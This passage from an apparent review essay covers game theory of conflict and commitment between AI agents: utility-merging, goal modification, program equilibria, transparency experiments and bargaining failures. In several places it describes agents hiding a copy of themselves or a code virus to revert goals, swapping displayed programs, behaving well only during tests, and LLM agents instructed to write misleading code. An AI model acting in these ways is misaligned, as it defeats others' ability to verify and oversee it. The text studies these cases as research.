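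The only weight on film that could satisfy both parties is exactly two-thirds, but at that weight the successor doesn't care how the memory machine is used. So they would have to add an instruction, such as giving two of the machine's five hours to the film, which would produce 12 units of film and 6 of protein results. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) identifies the general problem that some outcomes that fit the chosen weights may leave one party worse off than it would be without a deal. He suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that each choice of weights leads to a single outcome.

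Choosing the weights is the same bargain as before, so agents that couldn't agree on how to divide the cluster may find it no easier to agree on weights. Each agent also has to trust the other's commitment to merge. The studio's agent might hand over its share of the machines while hiding a copy of itself that still wanted only the film. A real merger, once complete, has an advantage over an ordinary treaty because neither original agent is left to break the deal. Before the merger, though, each has to be sure that the other is really giving up its resources and its old goal, and that may depend on whether they can read each other's programs.

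Clifton thinks this may not be possible for early AI systems. They might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a successor. Even if they could design one, making it transparent enough for a rival to trust might take so long that they fell dangerously behind.

### Merging when the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. Critch asks what a jointly owned machine should do when its owners have different beliefs as well as different goals. In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

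If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but a robot with fixed weights can't follow it. Whatever colour it sees, such a robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and splits it if her weight is in between.

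Critch proves that if a robot's plan can't be improved for one owner without making it worse for the other, the robot must judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has 90 per cent of the total weight, so she gets the cake. When the owners have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, and Critch's rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

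In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet, and at least one of them is wrong about the odds. The plan is efficient only according to their own beliefs. If red and green were in fact equally likely, each would get 15 on average, less than the 20 each would have had by splitting the cake.

It also makes the agreement harder to keep. When the robot sees red, Bob loses the whole cake because of something he thought had only a one in ten chance of happening, so he has a strong reason to want the robot reprogrammed. If the robot made three separate observations like this and saw red each time, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. Two AI agents might each agree to merge because each was confident that the evidence would soon give its own goals far more weight.

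Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob might have seen something that Alice hadn't, she should learn from his confidence instead of betting against it. Critch also points out that a machine that follows his rule acts as if it were finding out which goal is correct. He suggests that some people's sense that they discover moral answers by observing the world might come from a similar process. If so, an agent that seemed to have reasoned its way to another's values might only be carrying out the terms of a bet.

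### Goals that change under competition

An agent normally has a good reason to keep its goal. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a proposal to want thumbtacks instead by how many paperclips would result. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe an exception. If others can see at least part of the AI's goal and would treat the AI better if it had a different goal, it might get more paperclips by changing its goal. Acting differently while keeping the old goal wouldn't work, because the others are looking at the goal itself.

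In one example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Alice doesn't trust the promise, because once she has been nice, the AI has no reason to give her the reward. But if the AI visibly changes its goal so that it strongly prefers to keep its word, Alice can trust it, and both are better off.

Changing goals can also cause conflict. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. If one agent changes its goal so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make the same change, they get nothing, even though their goals are identical and each can see the other's.

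Miller and colleagues think that fierce competition might push many AI systems towards nearly the same goal. They imagine a world where resources are scarce, every system has the same technology, any system that falls slightly behind its rivals dies, and the systems fail to agree on limits to their competition. They all need allies, and a system is a more attractive ally if it cares more about not betraying its friends. If one system gives loyalty half the weight in its goals, a rival can do better by giving it 51 per cent. Each system has to give up a little more of its original goal to keep up, until almost nothing of it is left. If one goal wins more support than any other, only systems with that goal survive.

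They say this is only a possibility, and their examples show how it could fail, because the best goal may depend on the others' goals. Suppose an aggressive agent gets 4 when it meets a passive one, which gets nothing. Two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 1 each. This is a version of Chicken, so each kind does better than the other when it is rare, and the two do equally well when two-thirds of the agents are aggressive. At that point, 44 per cent of random meetings end in a fight, and the average agent gets 0.67 instead of the 2 it would get if everyone were passive. This could remain true even if all the agents knew each other's goals.

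Even if all the surviving systems had the same goal, that goal might be for each to ensure its own survival, and they would then be as opposed as the two copies that wanted the same unit of energy. Miller and colleagues accept this, and also note that if a shared goal made cooperation easier, the systems might agree to limit their competition, which would remove the pressure that had made them alike.

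The assumption of equal technology is also doubtful, because AI systems may improve at very different speeds. One system might become powerful enough to ignore the others, and would then have no reason to change its goal to please them. Beren Millidge, in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), contrasts "AI monotheism", where a single system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else, with "AI polytheism". The argument for convergence applies only to AI polytheism.

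A system could also fake the change. Miller and colleagues imagine one that adopts a friendlier goal but hides a virus near its code to restore the old one later. Its partners would have to search for such tricks, and so would the system itself, to protect its new goal.

Agents that sincerely adopt a shared goal may not keep it. In another of their examples, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI form an alliance, and each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, judged by their shared goal, peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The paperclip AI has now promised to oppose the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change that was bad for paperclips,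 but the thumbtack AI might then have found the alliance less attractive.

### Faithful agents with rival owners

Developers usually intend an agent to pursue the goal of whoever it works for, which economists call its principal. The two agents on the cluster are opposed because their principals are. Critch gives the example of a couple who can't agree on how a household robot should weigh their wishes. They might each buy one, and the robots would carry on the dispute. If two nations each built their own military AI, they could start an arms race that left each less time to check that its systems were safe.

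Conitzer uses self-driving cars to illustrate the difference between sharing information and sharing goals. Designers could give all the cars one objective but prevent them from sharing data to protect people's privacy, which would make the cars a team with incomplete information. Designers could instead let the cars share all their data but have each one serve its own passenger. If two of those cars reached the same gap in traffic, each would know that the other's passenger also wanted to go first, and more data wouldn't settle which should wait. Conitzer notes that people may be more willing to adopt cars that act on their behalf, so manufacturers may have a commercial reason to choose the second design.

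Conflict can be severe even when the principals want almost the same thing. In a game presented by Conitzer, two agents each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The service is only as good as its worse part, and each agent gets a payoff equal to the service's quality. The agent that supplied the worse part gets an extra 22, perhaps because its principal saved money. If the parts are equally good, each agent gets an extra 11.

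When both agents choose 100, each gets 111. If one drops to 90, it gets 112 and the other gets 90. The other would then do better by matching it or dropping to 80. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 11 each. This happens even though they know each other's payoffs throughout, and nearly all of what each could earn comes from the quality they both want.

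Conitzer suggests that people may avoid some results like this because of their cognitive limitations. Someone who didn't think through all ten steps might supply good work. If so, more capable agents could do worse than people in such a game, unless their principals changed the payoffs or made them commit to a standard.

Principals might also reduce conflict by changing who does what. Conitzer describes research with Catherine Moon on two people who serve together on two committees. In their example, repeated meetings can sustain cooperation if each person chairs one committee, but not if the same person chairs both or if either committee is taken alone.

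The same could work for the studio and the drug company if their agents shared two clusters. Suppose the agent that administers a cluster can gain 5 points by cheating on it, while the other agent can gain 1. Once either cheats, cooperation ends for good, and each agent loses 2 points per cluster on every later night. With a discount factor of 0.65, that future loss is worth about 3.7 points per cluster. An agent that administers both clusters would gain 10 points by cheating on both and lose only 7.4, so it cheats. If each agent administers one cluster, an agent that cheats on both gains 6 points and loses 7.4, so neither cheats. This works only if each agent can detect cheating on either cluster and responds by ending cooperation on both.

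## Whether agents can make promises hold by letting others read their decision procedures

In the one-night queue on the cluster, the studio's agent gains by jumping the queue even after it has promised to wait. The drug company's agent can predict this from its rival's goal. But suppose the drug company's agent could also read the program that will choose its rival's action, and found that this program waits whenever the other agent's program waits. The agents' goals would be the same as before, but each could now make its action depend on how the other will decide.

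### Games between programs

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised it in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, as long as the other side can inspect them.

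Suppose each agent submits a program that waits if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise jumps the queue.

1. Each program finds that the texts are identical and waits, so each agent gets 3.
2. If the studio's agent submits anything else, the drug company's program finds a different text and jumps.
3. The studio's agent then gets 1 if its program jumps and 0 if it waits. It can't get more than 1 by deviating, so it does better to keep the original program.

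The same is true of the drug company's agent, so these programs form an equilibrium in which both wait. This equilibrium doesn't require the agents to be patient or to meet again. When the agents chose actions directly, the studio's agent could switch from waiting to jumping while its rival kept waiting, and get 5. Now any change it makes to its own program also changes what its rival does.

Two programs that always jump are also an equilibrium, so the agents can still end up with 1 each. The cooperative equilibrium breaks easily. If two developers write the same rule but one adds a blank line, the texts differ and both programs jump. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other program to see what it does, so two programs that act alike get the same treatment however they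 are written.

Two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter 2020) describes a solution by Oesterheld. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, the program waits without running its rival. Otherwise it runs the rival's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that stops after about a hundred on average. The last program in the chain waits, the one that simulated it copies that, and so on back to the beginning. A rival that always jumps would get 5 when the program waits and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, far less than the 3 it could have had.

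### Programs that prove what the other will do

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its rival will do. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell analysed a program that jumps unless it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will wait. If the proof system proves only true statements, the program waits only against a rival that also waits, so no rival can exploit it.

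When two copies meet, each finds a proof that the other waits, so both wait, provided k is large enough. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It is surprising because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search, which in turn depends on a proof about its own search, and so on. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument begins with a sentence L, defined as "If L has a proof, then both programs wait."

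1. Suppose L has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. L, together with the fact that L has a proof, implies that both programs wait. So there is a proof that both programs wait.
3. Each program would find that proof, and would therefore wait.
4. These steps show that if L has a proof, both programs wait. But that is what L states, so the steps are themselves a proof of L.
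5. Since L has a proof, both programs wait.

Duclaux and colleagues show that the necessary proofs fit within the limit for every sufficiently large k, and they checked the result with Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof. Unlike the copy-only program, this one cooperates with many programs that don't resemble it, including one that always waits.

Small differences between such programs can change the outcome. If a program waits unless it can prove that its rival will jump, two copies of it will both jump, even though it looks more trusting. The argument above, with "jump" in place of "wait", shows that each copy proves the other will jump. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when this program meets the more suspicious one, it waits while the other jumps, which leaves it with 0. Two pairs of agents could therefore have identical goals and be equally able to read each other, yet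 one pair would get 3 each and the other 1 each, because their programs do different things when they find no proof.

### The commitment folk theorem

Programs can sustain many agreements besides one in which both agents wait. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) covers any two-player game in which the players can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. It proves that any pair of payoffs can occur in equilibrium if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, would produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. The commitments are voluntary, so a player can always decline to make one and play the original game.

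On the cluster, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by jumping. An equilibrium can therefore give both agents 3, but it can also favour one of them. Suppose both programs can read a coin toss. On heads both agents wait, and on tails only the studio's agent jumps. The studio's agent then averages 4 and the drug company's agent 1.5. These averages meet both conditions, as does the result when both agents always jump.

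Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem about disclosure, this one doesn't show that agents will reach a good equilibrium. This matters more in Chicken, where an agent can guarantee itself 1 by yielding. The agents could agree on 3 each, but they could also agree on 5 for either agent and 1 for the other. Even if they knew the theorem and every payoff, they wouldn't know which commitment to make.

### Reading only part of a program

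The theorem requires commitments that can respond to each other, but agents may have only partial information about one another. The studio's agent might be able to ask its rival some questions without seeing the rival's code, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information is enough for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 0 each, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator lost 1.

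The researchers used a library of eight programs, including ones that always cooperate or always defect, several that simulate the opponent, and the two proof-based programs described above. Each program received the probability that its opponent was each of the eight, but didn't see the opponent's code. It cooperated only if the programs it would cooperate with had a high enough total probability, a threshold the researchers called its caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, a program would defect if that total was 0.75.

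Transparency was the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Complete ignorance scores 0 and full identification scores 1. Narrowing eight equally likely programs to four gives a score of one third, and narrowing them to two gives two thirds. In one version of the experiment, programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in the other, if their code was similar.

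The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

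So agents can cooperate without reading everything, unless they insist on certainty. But mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the researchers also simulated populations of programs. In these simulations, programs became more common when they earned more than average. Every population ended in full cooperation when transparency was at or above the level in the table. Below that level, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection.

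This is encouraging evidence about which equilibrium agents might reach, but it concerns large populations that adjust over a long time, and two agents that meet once have no such process to guide them. The result also depends on which programs are included. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations reached cooperation, but adding two programs, one of which cooperated with everyone except the suspicious proof-based program, lowered the figure to 97.5 per cent. The sharp thresholds also assume a particular answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If that assumption is wrong, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but it also appears and disappears again at some lower levels.

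### Agents that learn while reading each other

People who understood the game wrote the programs in that library. Hutter instead asked whether agents that start with random behaviour could learn to cooperate. Two agents repeatedly played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation was worth 30 to each and mutual defection was worth 10. Each agent could predict how the other would respond to it and adjusted its behaviour after every round.

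Simple learners, which changed their behaviour as if the opponent would stay the same, always ended up defecting, even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's cooperative program. Against a rival that rewards cooperation and occasionally makes a mistake, an agent does slightly better by cooperating without checking, because its checks sometimes lead to needless retaliation. But once it stops checking, its rival can gain by defecting, and cooperation decays over a few hundred rounds.

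Hutter's other learners took account of how a change in their own behaviour would alter the rival's next change. They learned to cooperate, almost without fail under the best settings, and earned about 29 out of 30 under ordinary ones. The study's main result about the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore that transparent learning agents can reach cooperative equilibria. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites the study as showing that they do not, which is true only of the simple learners.

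In Chicken, transparency helped much less. Two drivers who both swerved got 30 each, but if only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. When both learners used the setting that did best overall, they averaged about 21, hardly better than the 20 that simple learners average when one always swerves for the other. Each was trying to make the other swerve. Some versions crashed regularly, losing 30 each, because both learners expected the other to give way.

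Agents can also learn to use a commitment device that doesn't involve reading code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, the 2025 paper that objected to making agents reveal their source code, trains agents that can propose plans and choose whether to commit to them. Suppose both agents on the cluster propose to wait, and the proposals become binding only if both accept. An agent that refuses leaves both free to jump and gets 1, while an agent that accepts gets 3. This is much easier to learn than how to respond to a program. The paper reports that its agents earned more than those trained by comparable methods in several tasks with mixed motives. But the device works only if something enforces the accepted plans, and the agents on the cluster had no way to enforce them.

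### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can write programs for each other to read. To test whether models understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner collected 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 per cent of the programs when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models made more mistakes about programs that acted partly at random. These were 2025 models, and later ones may read code better. But an error rate of 12 per cent would seriously weaken a promise that depends on reading code correctly, especially if a rival could write code designed to cause errors.

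The researchers then had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. After seeing each other's programs and the results, the agents wrote new programs, for ten cycles in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped, including by writing misleading code.

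According to another language model that classified the programs, the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that regularly used feints. They did not score much higher than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other types. In simulated populations based on these scores, the purely self-interested type took over in a grid-based coin-collecting game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

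It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could also cooperate by copying the opponent's last move, and the agents increasingly wrote programs that did this. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. The agents themselves could still read the old programs between cycles, and most of their new strategies responded to what they had seen. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave every agent the true code, so agents could deceive only by writing a misleading program, not by showing one program and running another.

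### Known goals compared with readable procedures

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reading a rival's decision procedure is more useful than knowing its goal, because an agent that knows the goal still defects. If the rival has submitted a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, an agent that reads the program can work out from its own payoffs that it should submit the same one. It doesn't need to know why the rival wants the computing time at stake.

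When agents bargain without knowing each other's goals, a readable commitment isn't always enough to get an efficient result. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the earlier theorem to players who have private information when they commit. The payoffs must now also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by acting as if its private information were different. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this condition can rule out efficient results, as it does for Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller. The seller could submit a program that exaggerates what the object is worth to her, and the buyer could read all of it without learning the true value. They would still miss some deals that they would have made if they had known each other's goals.

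One might object that the buyer and seller have read only programs written for the occasion, not each other's actual decision procedures. But if the seller could inspect everything that determines the buyer's choices, she could find the highest price he would pay, and so would learn his goal as well. That gives him a good reason to submit a short program that lets him make a promise without revealing what he wants.

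Being able to read each other's decision procedures matters more than knowing each other's goals when an agent would be tempted to break a promise. Knowing goals matters more when agents can't tell which promises would suit them both. In the game of Chicken, agents can have both kinds of knowledge and still disagree about who should yield.

In Powell's model, the agents fight over the upgrade because the studio's agent would give in to the temptation to demand more once it was stronger. The drug company's agent would have no reason to attack if it could read the other agent's program and see that the program would keep to a division both agents prefer to fighting. But that program would have to stay in control after the upgrade, and an upgrade that replaces the agent's software might remove the promise too.

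### Checking the code, running it and committing first

All this assumes that the program an agent shows is the one that will act. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each agent can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its rival but takes a different action. They prove that, as long as the agents don't choose their programs at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game in which players choose single actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing the program from outside doesn't solve the problem if an agent can recognise the tests, because it can behave well during them and differently when it acts for real.

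An imperfect check can be enough. Suppose the studio's agent can swap the copy-only program for one that jumps, and the swap goes unnoticed with probability q. The agent gets 5 if nobody notices and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. This is more than the 3 it gets by keeping its word only if q is above one half. The check has to be more reliable when the payoff from jumping alone is larger. If that payoff were 21 instead of 5, the agent would gain from the swap whenever q was above one tenth.

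On the cluster, the operator could receive both programs and run them itself, so that neither agent could swap its program for another. The operator wouldn't need to judge whether anyone had broken a promise. Without an operator, checking a procedure is at least as hard as checking a disclosed goal. A large neural network is much harder to read than a ten-line program, and an agent that shows its rival such a program also has to prove that the network can't override it.

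Reading another agent's code can take a lot of computation even when the code is genuine. Comparing two texts takes almost no time, but it leads to the brittle equilibrium. Simulation may need a hundred runs of the rival's program, which could be slow if the rival is a large model. Proof search is even more demanding, and Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical. They did not run the searches, but worked out what their proof-based programs would do. Even then, they could not fully settle 9 of the 78 pairings in a larger library of twelve programs. One program may need to prove that another's search will find nothing, and that proof could be longer than the limit allows.

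Agents may also gain by committing first. In Chicken, if the studio's agent visibly submits a program that always insists, the drug company's agent does best to yield, which gives it 1 and the studio's agent 5. One of Hutter's learners found this strategy. It stopped responding to its opponent's predicted action and went straight almost every time, scoring nearly 40 while its opponent got almost nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains nothing by rushing to submit a program that always jumps, because that program gets only 1 when it is visible.

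The drug company's agent could threaten to insist against any program that always insists. But once the studio's agent has committed, the drug company's agent would get 0 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat. The threat works only if it is in place before the studio's agent commits, so both agents have a reason to commit early, perhaps before reading anything about each other. If both submit programs that always insist, they get 0 each, and reading each other's programs afterwards is too late to help.

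## Why informed agents may still fail to settle on one agreement

In Chicken, an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the studio's agent thinks the drug company's agent will yield with probability q. Insisting brings 5 if the other yields and 0 if they clash, so its expected value is 5q. Yielding brings 3 if the other also yields and 1 if the other insists, so its expected value is 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Insisting is therefore better when q is above one third.

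If each agent thinks the other is as likely to yield as to insist, both insist and get 0. Each misjudges the other's plan despite knowing its goal. Knowing that the other is rational doesn't help. The studio's agent might reason that its rival expects it to insist and will therefore yield. The drug company's agent can reason the same way with the roles reversed, and both arguments fit everything the agents know.

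Informed agents can clash even when both correctly judge how likely the other is to yield. Suppose each agent yields one third of the time and insists two thirds of the time. Each is then indifferent between its two actions, so this is an equilibrium. Both insist in 4 cases out of 9, and each agent averages 1.67 points, compared with 3 if both yielded.

A coin toss that both can see would do better. If the coin lands heads, the studio's agent insists and the other yields, and if it lands tails, they swap. Each averages 3, and nobody has to enforce the result, because an agent that insists when it should yield gets 0 instead of 1. But the studio's agent would prefer a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, which also needs no enforcement and would give it an average of 3.8 and the other agent 2.2. The agents therefore still disagree about which coin to use, and if each holds out for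 the one it prefers, they are in another game of Chicken.

### Strikes and wars between informed sides

In Rubinstein's model of bargaining, informed players agree at once because the game has only one equilibrium. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, point out that bargaining models usually ignore the actions parties can take against each other while they disagree. When economists include these actions, informed players do not always agree at once.

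Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, studied a union and a firm that negotiate a wage over many periods, with the union deciding in each period whether to strike. They found equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before they agree, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. They thought the same could happen in tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars.

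In that model, only the union can do damage. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) let both sides hurt each other and chose assumptions that favour peace. Fighting wins nothing, both sides like peace best, and peace is itself an equilibrium. Agreements are permanent and neither side grows stronger, so fear of broken promises or of a shift in power can't explain the fighting.

In a version on the cluster, each agent now has five hours a night, and they take turns proposing a permanent division. On any night without an agreement, each can leave the other alone or sabotage its jobs. If neither sabotages, each gets 5. If only one does, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 0. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.95.

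1. One equilibrium is to agree on five hours each straight away.
2. In another, one agent accepts about 3 hours and the other takes 7. If the first refuses, the other sabotages it for a night and then offers much the same terms. The other is willing to pay for that night of sabotage because, if it held back, both would go back to expecting an even split.
3. There is a matching equilibrium with the roles reversed.
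4. Now suppose both agents expect to fight for nine nights and then split the hours evenly, and expect that whichever of them tries to make peace sooner will end up with the bad terms.
5. Nine nights of nothing followed by 5 hours a night is worth as much as a steady 0.95⁹ × 5 = 3.15 hours. Making peace early is worth at most 3.05. So both fight for nine nights and then sign an agreement that they could have had at the start.

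The 3.05 comes from Slantchev's formula for the worst terms a proposer can face when both sides are equally patient. If the proposer has s hours in peacetime and can secure v while under attack, those terms are v + (s − v)/(1 + δ), which here is 1 + 4/1.95. The fight is shorter when the agents can hurt each other less. For example, if a victim of sabotage could still secure 3 hours, the same threat would sustain only four nights of fighting. Slantchev notes that negotiating faster doesn't solve the problem, because each round of fighting is then shorter and does less harm.

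Slantchev sees this fear of an early settlement in the Vietnam War. Under President Johnson, neither side seriously tried to open negotiations, and each thought that stopping first would give the other an advantage. His other main case is Japan in 1945, where commanders who no longer expected to win still wanted to fight an invasion, hoping that heavy American losses would bring better terms. But they badly overestimated the losses they could inflict. Slantchev's model assumes nobody makes such mistakes, and he concedes it can't explain why Japan gave up the plan.

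It is also unclear why an offer of peace should bring worse terms. Slantchev suggests that a state may fear looking weak or worry about public opinion. The fear of looking weak makes sense when strength and resolve are hidden. But in his model, both sides already know everything about each other, so an offer reveals nothing, and the expectation of worse terms, which keeps them fighting, is harder to justify.

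Powell objects more generally that the fighting equilibria are worse for both sides than peaceful ones that are also available. Without a convincing theory of why states would choose to fight, he thinks these equilibria offer "at best a weak resolution" of the puzzle of war. Clifton likewise thinks agents who correctly anticipate each other's strategies are unlikely to settle on a combination that is bad for both.

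This is a good objection to the nine nights of sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that informed agents will find a peaceful agreement. Any immediate division that gives each agent between 3.15 and 6.85 hours is better for both than the fight. The agents rank those divisions in opposite orders, so ruling out the fight would not determine which one they choose.

### Two fair answers instead of one

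Alvin Roth and his colleagues spent several years testing how people make that choice. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1979 experiment in which pairs of players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. If they didn't agree in time, neither won anything. The players sat at separate terminals and could exchange messages anonymously.

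The lottery was a way of controlling the players' goals. A player who cares only about winning wants as many tickets as possible, whatever the prize. So in the standard theory, each player knows the other's payoffs without knowing the other's prize, and learning that prize should change nothing.

In one game, pairs of players divided lottery tickets that gave one player a chance to win $1.25 and the other a chance to win $3.75. In the eight pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the players divided the tickets almost equally. In the eleven pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received on average 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets than the other. A gap of 50 points would have given both the same expected winnings. The divisions also varied about four times as much among pairs who knew both prizes as among those who knew less.

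In a later experiment, the researchers stated the prizes in chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth, still split the tickets about equally. They seem to have needed a comparison that both would recognise as relevant to fairness, which money provided, rather than just any number to argue about.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then separated the effects of who knew what. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. In half the sessions, the instructions told both players who would know which prizes. In the other half, each player learned only that the other might or might not know their prize. The lecture slides Stanford's *Nash Bargaining* give the share of pairs that failed to agree:

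| Who knew both prizes | Both told who knew what | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The division players agreed on depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that agreements in these experiments clustered around two divisions. One gave each player half the tickets. The other gave each player expected winnings of $4, with 80 per cent of the tickets going to the $5 player and 20 per cent to the $20 player.

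Knowing both prizes seems to have created a rival standard of fairness. Half each was the only division that stood out when the players lacked that knowledge. Once they had it, the $5 player had a good reason to ask for more, and the $20 player had an equally good reason to refuse.

The evidence that this made bargaining fail more often is weaker. When the players weren't told who knew what, failures rose from 8 to 26 per cent once both knew the prizes. When they were told, failures rose only from 14 to 17 per cent. The second comparison is the relevant one because complete information requires common knowledge, and a rise of three points is too small to be strong evidence. Bargaining failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't be sure of this. The $20 player may then have taken an honest demand for 80 per cent as a bluff.

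People who know each other's payoffs can also agree easily. Roth and Malouf describe an earlier study in which ten pairs met face to face to divide 60 chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. Every pair gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that both earned 40 cents. Equal earnings seems to have been the only standard that occurred to them, or at least nobody wanted to argue for another in person.

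The players in these experiments may have failed to agree because they didn't fully know each other's goals, if some of them cared about fairness and nobody knew how much. But even an agent with no interest in fairness might refuse less than half because it expects the other to concede half.

Roth and Schoumaker tested the effect of such expectations. Each player had a prize of $40 or $10 and played 25 games. Some played the first 15 against a computer, believing it was another person. With one group, the computer held out for an equal division of the tickets or gave in to one. With another, it did the same with a division near 20–80 in favour of the $10 player. The players then played ten games against members of their own group, and each could see how the other had recently played.

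Each group kept to the division it had learned. In games that ended in agreement, the $40 players averaged 49.7 per cent of the tickets in the first group and 27.3 per cent in the second. In a control group that had never played the computer, they averaged 43.2 per cent. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of its 50 games, and the control group in 15, though this difference was not statistically significant.

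This gives Powell part of the theory he asked for, since it shows that experience can select an agreement, which then sustains itself. But shared experience is a fragile basis for peace between strangers, who may have learned to expect different shares. A $40 player who had learned to expect half the tickets and a $10 player who had learned to expect 80 per cent would together demand 130 per cent of them, though the researchers didn't test such a pairing. AI agents trained by different companies could also have incompatible expectations when they meet.

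### Demands that cannot both hold

The economist Thomas Schelling described two people haggling over a house by post. Whoever first makes a binding final offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) quote this example in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* and find something similar in the 1962 war between China and India. Both countries had moved troops into the same disputed mountains, and according to the paper, neither could back down even though neither wanted a war.

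A model by Ellingsen and Miettinen partly answers Powell. Suppose each agent on the cluster can try to bind itself to demand all ten hours, and that the attempt takes very little effort and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If both fail, they split the hours evenly. Binding itself raises an agent's share from five hours to ten if the rival has failed, and makes no difference if the rival has succeeded, because the agent then gets nothing either way. Both agents therefore try. In 81 per cent of cases both succeed and get nothing, and each agent averages less than one hour.

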